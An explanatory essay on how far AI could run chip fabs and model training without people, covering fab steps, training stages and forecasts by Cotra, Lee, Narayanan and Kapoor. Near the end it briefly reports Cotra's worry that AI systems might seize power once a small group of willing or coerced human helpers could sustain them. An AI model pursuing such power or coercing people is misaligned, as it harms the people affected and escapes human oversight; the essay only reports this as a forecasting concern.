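# Limits of AI autonomy in chip fabrication and large model training

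## How AI chips are made, how large models are trained, and what autonomy would mean

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these parameters by running enormous amounts of text through the network, which takes thousands of AI chips weeks or months for the largest models. The two industries depend on each other, because training a leading model requires advanced chips and the companies that train such models are among the largest buyers of those chips.

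Few firms cover more than one part of this chain. Nvidia designs AI chips but owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers). It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design. The leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC buys its machines from specialised suppliers. One of them, the Dutch company ASML, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

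### From bare wafer to finished chip

A wafer is a polished disc, usually 300 millimetres across, cut from a bar of very pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how a single layer is made on it. First, a machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another coats the film with photoresist, which reacts to light. A lithography machine then uses light to project a pattern from a plate, called the reticle, onto the resist, through lenses or mirrors that shrink it. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and machines for coarser layers use wavelengths of up to 365 nanometres. With the most common kind of resist, the exposed areas become soluble and a developer washes them away. Gases or chemical baths then etch away the material that the resist no longer protects.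 Some layers also need ion implantation, where a machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The remaining resist is then removed.

Light bends and interferes on its way from the reticle to the wafer, so engineers often deliberately distort the reticle's pattern to print the one they want. Calculating this distortion is called computational lithography, and Li explains that it draws on data from the machines and test wafers as well as on algorithms.

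Between these operations, the fab cleans and measures the wafers. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), a study of the fluorinated chemicals that chip-making releases, describes how fabs use plasma to strip residues from wafers and the insides of machines repeatedly as the layers build up. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, most chipmakers allow no more than ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometres in a cubic metre of cleanroom air, and none larger, because one speck can ruin a chip. For measurement, fabs rely partly on optical methods that determine a film's thickness without damaging it.

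Then the cycle starts again. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, each of which must line up with the others to within nanometres. ASML's pages give the total number of steps as "hundreds" in one place and "thousands" in another, probably because the two figures use different definitions of a step. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) gives firmer figures, using factory records of 22 lots (batches of wafers that travel together) from the summer of 2025. The median route had 646 steps, but the data contain only 57 distinct steps because every lot repeated the same operations many times. For each step, the records list processing time separately from time spent waiting in a rack, in transport, loading, on hold and in rework, any of which can delay a wafer even when no machine is slow.

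Cycle time is the time it takes to turn bare silicon into finished chips, before packaging. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, which in 2021 put it at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

Every step has a process recipe, which specifies the gas, temperature, time, power and other settings that one machine uses to carry it out. IT-Online reported in June 2026 that TSMC feeds hundreds of thousands of process parameters, from thousands of steps, into its process-control models. Engineers can reuse some of their earlier work for each new chip. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) estimates that products of the same technology share around 90% of their sequence of operations, and products of different technologies around 50%.

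Finally, the fab tests the chips electrically. The share that work is called the yield, which falls as defect density and chip size increase. A diamond saw cuts the wafer apart, and packaging turns the pieces into parts a computer can use. Packaging for Nvidia's Blackwell, a recent AI chip, joins several chip parts and stacks of high-bandwidth memory into one product, according to Techzine's *Nvidia and TSMC start production of Blackwell chips*. Packaging can happen far from the fab. When Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona fab in late 2025, Tom's Hardware noted that the chips still had to go to Taiwan to be completed.

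### Who does the work in a fab

Robots carry the wafers from machine to machine. The engineers have narrow specialities, which TSMC's job descriptions set out fairly clearly. A process engineer looks after one family of steps, such as etching, lithography or wet cleaning, and develops and stabilises its recipes, partly through planned experiments. A yield engineer looks for defects and traces them to their cause. TSMC's *Engineering Positions* describes the equipment engineer as the person who keeps the machines available by maintaining them, warming them up and troubleshooting. An integration engineer connects these groups, talks to the customer and brings the customer's requirements back into the fab, according to a posting for TSMC's Taiwanese sites (TSMC, 2026).

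Suppose chips near the edge of the wafer start to fail. The yield engineer inspects wafers at several points in the process and traces the problem to one etching step. The process engineer for etching checks whether the recipe has drifted and runs a few trial wafers. If the recipe is sound, the engineers suspect the machine, and an equipment technician in a cleanroom suit opens it, replaces a worn part and checks the result. Someone then has to confirm that the machine is fit for that etching step before it processes customers' wafers again.

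Technicians have distinct trades too. TSMC (2026) expects an equipment technician in Arizona to spend more than 90% of working time on the factory floor, typically in 12-hour shifts because the fab never closes. Process technicians work in an office, where they monitor wafers and alarms on up to 25 software systems. Facility technicians work with the pipes, pumps and cables that supply gases, chemicals, water and electricity. Training in TSMC's *2026 Technician Apprenticeship Program (Facilities, Equipment, and Process)* takes 12 to 18 months for equipment technicians, 20 to 24 for process technicians and 48 for facility technicians.

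Some of the work stays with the equipment supplier instead of passing to the chipmaker's own staff. ASML's *Become a customer support engineer* reports more than 6,000 support engineers for more than 4,000 machines in customers' fabs, or roughly one and a half engineers per machine from a single supplier. Some stay with one fab, while others travel to install machines, move them, or restart one that local staff cannot. An idle machine can cost its owner thousands of dollars a minute.

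### From small experiments to a finished model

The leading laboratories disclose little about how they train their best models, so the stages of training are easiest to follow in an open project. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion parameters and competes with strong open models, though it is not the most capable model of its time. It was trained in a long sequence of stages, each starting from the result of the one before.

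Before any computing, a team decides whether to train a model at all, and for what purpose. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, attributes many failed projects to teams training models they did not need. Once a team has a purpose, it usually modifies a proven design and tests each change with an ablation, a small training run that differs from a comparison run in one respect. In Hugging Face's experience, reasoning alone is a poor guide to which changes will help. For example, training on a large archive of scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers seem like ideal material.

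Small runs can also mislead, and people have to judge which of their results will hold at full size. The K2 Team chose its mixture of training data by predicting scores at full scale, rather than simply picking the mixture that scored best in small ablations, and ended with one heavier in ordinary web text. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) found in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that the usual quick measures of a half-finished model did not correlate reliably with its quality after the later stages of training. They instead put each candidate through a short, fixed piece of later training and compared the outcomes.

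Developers prepare the training data at the same time. The K2 Team gathered web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. It also used other models to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a large share of the data. People choose the sources, how to filter them and how much of each to use.

In pre-training, the parameters start at random values and the network learns to predict the next token. This stage takes most of the computing power, so the K2 Team fixed its main choices beforehand. For instance, it took the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) from a rule fitted across models of several sizes. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, with a revised data mixture in the second. Most decisions during the run are responses to problems. Hugging Face describes debugging the data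 supply at two in the morning, sudden jumps in the error, and a fault in how the work was divided among chips, which damaged the training without obvious signs. Its team restarted their own 3-billion-parameter model after 1 trillion of 11 trillion tokens, having decided that a sound run was worth more than the work they would lose.

Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally unsuited to practical use as it stands. Many developers now add mid-training, which continues the same prediction task on better-chosen material. The K2 Team mid-trained its model on 1.9 trillion tokens, mixing in records of AI agents at work and extending the length of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

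Post-training then shapes the behaviour that users see. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions this way, for search, office-based knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should. The team merged their parameters into one model, looked for remaining weaknesses, and repaired them with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked demonstrations. People pick the tasks, write or approve the scoring, and respond when a recipe fails. For example, when the mathematics recipe made the smallest model's answers less varied, the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.

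Developers evaluate the model throughout, since a test result at one stage may require them to return to the data. Towards the end, they run safety tests and decide whether to release the model.

Training a large model may take very few people. Hugging Face guesses that two or three could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and that each further speciality in post-training needs a few more. The pre-training guess is for the main work by a well-equipped team, and excludes the many people whose published designs, software and mistakes that team draws on.

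### What autonomy would mean

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has proposed the definitions that fit these two industries best. In a 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector's output if all the people vanished from it, and what would happen if all the AI vanished instead.

Write $Y$ for the output of people and AI together, $Y_{AI}$ for the output of AI alone and $Y_{P}$ for that of people alone. Cotra's three levels then become three inequalities:

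- Adequacy: $Y_{AI} > 0$. AI can produce something without people, however slowly and badly.
- Parity: $Y_{AI} > Y_{P}$. Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: $Y_{AI} > Y$. Removing the people would raise output.

Farming shows why the first threshold is real. Cotra estimates that agriculture would lose well over 90% of its yield without its machinery. Without people it would lose 100%, as it would have a thousand years ago, because nobody would run the machines. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other productive. A machine can therefore multiply a sector's output many times without bringing the sector any closer to running without people. In chess, by contrast, a person working with a chess program can match it only by deferring to it on every move, so including the person adds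 expense without improving play.

At parity, people may still do many important subtasks better than AI, and removing them could still be a serious setback, though a smaller one than removing the AI. Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation of AI R&D" requires that the leading company would slow by less than 25% if it dismissed all its technical staff. She places that somewhat beyond parity.

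She applies the levels to two sectors. AI research is the work of improving models, including training runs. AI production is the making and powering of the hardware, from fabs and the suppliers of their machines to power plants. Even if a fab ran without people, AI production would therefore not be adequate if the power plant still needed a crew. It is also unclear where the sector ends. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, the moderator Clara Collier objected that chips depend on mining, logistics and thousands of components, and that it is hard to separate them from the rest of the economy. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would have to cover the long tail of such jobs.

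Two difficulties come with these definitions. Nobody is likely to observe adequacy in research when it arrives, because no company would hand its research to AI systems at the moment when they could barely manage it. And capability is not the same as use. In *Self-sufficient AI*, an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines AI systems that could maintain the power grid but have never received the robots to do so. If everyone died, such systems might fail, although they had the skill. (She thinks a fully self-sufficient AI population more likely than not within ten years.)

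With the definitions in hand, one can separate three claims that public discussion tends to run together.

A claim that AI speeds up the work is a claim about how $Y$ grows when AI contributes, so it needs a stated measure. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that equipment throughput, labour productivity, the time to compute a reticle pattern and the cycle time are different quantities. Software that computes the pattern in an hour instead of a day does not shorten the weeks a wafer then spends in the fab.

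"AI does most of the tasks" refers to the share of tasks that machines do. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while companies go on hiring people for the remainder. How much the remainder matters depends on how the tasks affect one another. For illustration, suppose that machines complete each step of a 646-step route unaided 99% of the time, that failures are independent, and that any failure halts the lot until a person intervenes. Then $0.99^{646}$, or about 0.15% of lots, would finish without human help. At 99.99% per step, the figure is about 94%. A small change in the share of work that machines do can therefore determine whether nearly all lots need human help or only a few do.

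"AI needs nobody" means at least adequacy. Adequacy does not follow from the other two, as farming shows, and it does not imply them. An AI that needed nobody might produce far less than people and AI do together.

### Physical, know-how and organisational obstacles

What stands between today's arrangements and adequacy differs in kind, and the kinds call for different remedies.

Some obstacles are physical constraints of matter, energy and time, and greater intelligence helps only to the extent that it finds a way around them. In a fab, each layer has to be in place before the next can go on top, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait weeks to see its effect on a finished chip. Training also involves waiting. Post-training the largest K2 model took 13.3 days of machine time, not counting pauses to prepare data, run ablations and queue for chips.

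Other limits come from a lack of data or know-how. Fabs often cannot measure every wafer or every step, partly because measuring machines are slow and expensive (*Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2026). Whoever controls the process, whether a person or an AI, has to infer what was not measured. In model training, some know-how exists but stays inside companies. Singhal and colleagues observe that frontier models now go through mid-training, but developers have published little about how they build that stage.

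Organisational obstacles come from rules, responsibilities and incentives. A fab lets a machine perform an operation on a product only after qualifying it for that combination. A model developer in a regulated industry may need to prove to the regulator exactly what went into the model. Hugging Face counts this among the few good reasons for a company to train its own model.

Many delays combine these kinds. Qualification, for example, is a rule that management could in principle change quickly. But the evidence behind it may come from trial wafers, which take time to process, and someone has to know which measurements of those wafers matter.

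## The case that people will be needed for decades

A person can expect AI systems to improve quickly and still expect fabs and laboratories to need people for decades. In Cotra and Lee, Lee accepts that AI systems might have the cognitive abilities to sustain themselves within ten years, but doubts that they would have the bodies to do it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor maintain that their argument holds however fast AI methods advance. An engineer at a Samsung fab imagines an AI that does all desk work at ten times human speed, and concludes that chip output would still grow only modestly faster. A new benchmark record would therefore do little to change any of their minds.

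### Lee on robots and the last 1%

Lee's forecast is about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could keep growing their own population if every person died. That is more demanding than adequacy in AI production. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To sustain itself, AI would have to do the physical work that people now do in mines, power plants, fabs and everywhere in between.
2. Machines that take over most of a job usually leave a small remainder, and someone has to be on the spot to do it.
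3. Only robots with roughly the range of a human body could take over that remainder everywhere, and they would have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair as well as dexterous.
4. No such robots exist, and a working prototype takes a decade or two to become a mass product.

So people remain necessary for decades, even if AI is clever enough much sooner.

Lee bases the fourth premise on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee says he doesn't know exactly why. He doubts that the hardware needed a breakthrough. He guesses that the reasons are some mixture of the engineering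 needed to make the robots reliable and repairable, the cost of the people who maintain them, and the thin profits on delivering lunch.

Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. The cars now work, but the taxi company still needs years to expand because it has to build factories and obtain regulatory approval. Lee expects humanoid robots to follow a similar course. Even after there is a prototype with all the relevant abilities of a person, he thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable copies.

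Durability matters as much to this argument as dexterity. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out would not pay for itself, however skilled its hands were. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years, and a cut finger heals. Lee thinks ordinary manufacturing may not be able to match this. He points out that engineers can build airliners but are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

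His second premise is partly about cost. A simple robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid could, provided a person sets the box of parts beside it. Companies then have good reason to buy the simple robot and keep the person. The jobs left for people are also geographically scattered. If a fab depends on a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine to handle problems that the machines there cannot. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support a largely robotic AI civilisation. Lee answered that it would take tens of millions, though he later said he did not know whether the figure was millions or hundreds of millions.

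Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. These numbers imply a more than 40% chance that it arrives between 20 and 50 years from now, and a 30 to 40% chance that it arrives later. He finds the numbers hard to give and describes the forecast as a strong intuition from writing about robotics. The forecast covers self-sufficient AI as a whole, not just fabs.

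If thin profits held Starship back, a more profitable industry such as chipmaking might move faster. Collier, the moderator, raised this point about TSMC, which seems to have a much stronger incentive to automate. Lee questioned whether people were the bottleneck. He argued that automation would save only the workers' salaries unless a fab would run dramatically faster without them. He agreed that building more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the obstacle was expertise that Taiwanese staff find hard to write down. He said he did not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

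He would watch the spread of humanoid robots. If their numbers rose rapidly while they became cheaper and easier to repair, he would be persuaded that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon. Their hands would not need to be very good, because people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. If companies could put humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. If robotics progressed rapidly but there were still very few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

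### Narayanan and Kapoor on invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar timescale from the history of technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require companies, habits and laws to change.

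Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from software. The language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the innovation, and individuals who create simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes later, as people change what they do to suit the technology.

The limit on innovation is the need to learn in the real world. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in only hours by playing against itself, because it could play as many games as its computers allowed and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and driving in those conditions produced better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the one before. Much of what organisations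 know is also unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each company, may have to go through the loop separately.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers will not always have to write special rules for them. But he says the systems can often learn this only by doing tasks inside real organisations. By this reasoning, a fab is a difficult place for AI to learn, since mistakes are expensive and trials use up real wafers. Small training experiments are much easier, because a failed one wastes little more than computing time.

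Adoption is also limited by how quickly people and organisations change. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factories around production lines and worked out by experiment how to organise and train workers for the new layout. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old and describe general office use rather than use by engineers in a fab.

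"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. One example is a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. Errors like this are hard to catch before a system is in use, so hospitals and regulators have reason to move slowly.

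Invention has limits too, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when the field neglected neural networks for decades, and new approaches may have to wait for better hardware. But the argument does not depend on invention being slow, because innovation and adoption would still take time even if invention became arbitrarily fast.

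When a task is automated, its cost and value tend to fall, and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to spend more and more of their time directing and checking AI systems, with no single moment at which AI replaces a large part of the workforce. They present this as the median outcome, without probabilities, and decline to predict what happens once AI is far more advanced than it is today.

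The main challenge to this view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation helps build a better one. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

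They have since given the possibility more attention. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told machine-learning researchers that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, he said, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities.

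Narayanan told Cotra that it would count against his view if AI systems carried over what they learn in games to open-ended tasks, or if simulations became realistic enough to replace experience. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. When Cotra described AI companies giving their own systems broad authority, with AI leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money, Narayanan said that would substantially change his views.

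### The narrower view that only fabrication is slow

The Samsung engineer, who builds AI models for a fab in the United States, estimates that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, the growth rate of chip output would rise by 20 to 30% over the next two to three years. For the most advanced chips, an assumed growth rate of 14% a year would rise to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years at 18.2%, capacity would be 1.65 times its starting level, about 11% more than the 1.48 times it would reach at 14%.

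In this scenario, AI takes over or greatly speeds up the desk work of process, equipment and yield engineers. It finds the causes of defects faster, plans new fabs and trains technicians. But a fab still has to wait for lithography machines to arrive and concrete to harden. Improving yield still means running wafers through the whole process, because a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only at high volume. AI learns more from each trial, but each trial takes about as long as before.

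Capable humanoid robots would not change the estimate much. The engineer argues that advanced fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repair, so robots could add only a little output by making fewer mistakes. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could also cause enormous losses, and fabs would want months of testing before they trusted one.

The engineer is 70 to 80% confident about which bottlenecks matter but calls the 20 to 30% estimate a guess. The engineer relied heavily on an AI model to write the essay, which puts ASML's output of EUV machines at about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The essay is useful as an argument from someone who works in a fab, but its figures need support from other sources.

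The engineer would change their mind if simulation could predict yield accurately without real wafers, if ASML tripled its output within two years, if there were a new way to print fine patterns without EUV machines, or if concrete could reach full strength in hours. The engineer would also take note of past cases where automation removed the need for physical trials in a comparably complex industry.

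### Where these views conflict

Lee thinks that cheap, durable humanoid robots could bring self-sufficient AI much closer, while the engineer expects them to add little to chip output. Both could be right, because the engineer is estimating how fast $Y$ would grow, while Lee is asking whether AI could sustain $Y_{AI}$ without any human help. Adding technicians to a well-staffed fab may do little for its output, but a fab that relies on technicians for repairs will eventually stop if they all leave.

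They also disagree about which work people would keep. Lee can imagine an AI making all of a society's high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect almost the reverse, with machines doing more of the work and people keeping control. This is partly a recommendation, so their forecast depends on people choosing to keep control. Narayanan accepted in Cotra and Narayanan that competition may push companies to increasingly leave decisions to AI, but he expects that to happen gradually over decades.

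The engineer is least confident that progress will be slow in software. More efficient algorithms could let AI improve rapidly without additional chips, and the engineer does not rule out a takeoff of less than a year this way. Lee's argument concerns physical work, so it has little bearing on this possibility. The case for a long human role in training frontier models therefore rests mainly on Narayanan and Kapoor. Their account of serious mistakes and slow-changing organisations fits a hospital or a fab better than an AI laboratory, which can test many ideas cheaply and has strong reasons to adopt its own tools.

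## The case that capable AI will remove the need for people within years

Cotra's argument starts in the AI laboratory, where a long human role is hardest to defend, and reaches the fab only at the end. It has four steps:

1. AI agents become able to advance AI research without people, and soon afterwards do it better without them.
2. The systems that come out of this research learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's systems need.
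3. Companies put those systems to work in fabs, power plants and the rest of AI production, because it pays.
4. Factories build enough robots and other machines for the systems to operate.

Whether AI can take over research depends on training runs and the experiments behind them, while adoption and machine-building depend on fabs and their suppliers. Learning from less data involves both, because training has to produce the ability and only work in a fab can show whether it is good enough there. Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, have worked out the economics of the physical expansion in more detail than Cotra has.

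### Research without people

In her post on the three levels for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that if AI agents replaced all the people in AI research today, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She is not certain, because agents can already work for long stretches, start other agents and leave notes for one another. Tens of thousands of them, writing a lot of terrible code, might push the frontier forward a little over several years.

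Cotra expects adequacy in research within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later. At parity, AI research would have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thinks progress would then accelerate enough for research to reach supremacy within another year. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, predicts a faster timeline, with at least a 60% chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028.

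*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Cotra's median dates for parity as early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production. The post's own forecasts are later, early 2031 and late 2034, although the second also covers the ability to win wars. The gap of two and a half years between Cotra's dates is probably longer than the lag she expects between research and production. If each stage has a small chance of taking very long, the gap between two medians is longer than the median wait. For example, the post's median date for AI beating top experts at any research they can do remotely is about 3.5 years after its median date for research parity, but the median wait between the two is only about 1.75 years.

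Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is "more likely than not within 10 years" and possible within five. This is in some tension with her median forecast of mid-2032 for production parity, since a sector at parity can already produce something without people. But self-sufficiency also requires lasting growth, and she may have changed her mind between the two forecasts.

### How software could improve itself on the same chips

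AI research could accelerate sharply even without new chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find better algorithms. If this feedback loop keeps speeding up, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

Whether the feedback loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* proposes testing whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same.

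In a simple model, let $r$ be the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling software quality doubles the AI workforce. Each doubling in quality then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months and $r=2$, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If $r=1$, each takes 12 months. If $r=0.5$, the next two take 24 and 48 months, and progress keeps slowing.

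According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research suggest a good chance that the value is above one, though it could be below. Those estimates are based on research that people did while the supply of chips was growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide it between running themselves and running their experiments, so the past value may be too optimistic.

The agents also need to choose their experiments well. In early 2026, Redwood Research reported that agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on large software projects, where they could write tests, check their work easily and keep correcting it. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. Developers have released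 stronger models since then, but the gap between the two results shows how agents could transform programming at an AI company well before they could replace its researchers.

### From the laboratory to the fab

Cotra expects that once AI research reaches supremacy, it will produce systems that learn from orders of magnitude less data. Those systems could then learn robot control, mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. After that, she thinks, production would depend mainly on deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

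In Cotra and Lee, Lee objected that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI systems on the work of the experts in Taiwan, because automating that work is profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

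Both replies depend on practice, which is slow and expensive in a fab, whereas Redwood's agents succeeded at software because a failed attempt took little time or money. Cotra's case for fabs therefore requires AI systems to learn from much less data, and success in software research is only weak evidence that they will.

Cotra also disagrees with Lee about robots. She thinks their control software is more likely to be the limit than their bodies, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, few of them very useful, and better AI could put many of them to work. She expects robots to gain many physical skills at about the same time, as models gained coding, conversation and essay writing when developers trained them on very broad data. Programmers had automated earlier skills, such as arithmetic and chess, with specialised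 methods.

She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year. In *How fast could robot production scale up*, the research institute Epoch AI urges caution about the present trend because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most current buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, so today's sales are a poor guide to demand for robots that do useful work. Epoch still counts the growth as some evidence, because humanoid production is rising faster than that of many products at a similar stage.

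### Why profit would bring automation to fabs early

When Lee doubted that automation would make fabs dramatically faster, Cotra answered that the profit would come mostly from having more fabs. AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, and she does not think TSMC is expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. Collier added that American efforts to bring chipmaking home keep running into a shortage of trained workers. If AI and robots could do this work, companies could build fabs where those workers are scarce. Suppliers further up the chain have less to gain from automating one specialised job, so Cotra relies on general-purpose robots to automate their work.

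In her post on self-sufficient AI for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI companies, fabs and equipment makers will race to automate as soon as AI can handle every part of its own production. In her view, the industry is not a heavily regulated one that sells to consumers, and its culture favours new technology. If one part of the chain lagged, an AI company could take over that work itself. She therefore doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread use within the industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the capabilities, though she calls this an open research problem.

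The pursuit of profit can remove a bottleneck only if more money or labour would relieve it. If a shortage of trained staff limits the number of new fabs, automation would be worth a great deal. If the limit is lithography machines or electricity, even a fab that needed no staff could not open until these were available. TSMC's failure to keep up with demand is consistent with either explanation. Taking over a lagging supplier would also be hard where only one exists, as with ASML and its EUV machines.

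### People who take instructions from AI

Before robots can do all the physical work, AI could direct the people doing it. Lee and Cotra expect this stage to come before full autonomy, and *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how it might work. Workers would carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones. An AI system would monitor their work, advise each of them in real time, look for improvements to the whole factory and adjust plans across many sites. This requires cheap sensors and capable AI but does not require better robots, so it could spread comparatively quickly if people and regulators accepted it.

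Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough gains:

- About 2 times from bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best.
- About 3 times from bringing ordinary firms closer to the level of the best.
- About 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

An online version of the note, *The industrial explosion*, suggests that this could happen within a few years.

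The estimate is for the whole physical economy, and a leading fab would probably gain much less. TSMC already leads its industry, so it has little to gain from catching up with better-run firms. Extra manual workers would not help much either, because robots already carry the wafers.

More important for autonomy, AI could change which people a fab needs. An equipment technician at TSMC now needs at least a year's training. If an AI system had the know-how and could explain each movement through an earpiece, someone with far less training might be able to make repairs. The fab would still produce nothing without people, so $Y_{AI}$ would remain zero, but the fab would no longer depend on a small group of experts.

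Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI depends on. She guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. The number matters to her because AI systems might seize power. Once they needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough to sustain them.

### Robots that build more robots

The next stage in Davidson and Hadshar's account is an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, so no single robot would have to copy itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also discusses an industrial explosion, alongside a surge in new technology.

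Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. Physical tasks are more varied than those in AI research, and data about them is expensive to collect. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas millions of robots would take years to build. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, and guess a doubling time of one to four years for robots.

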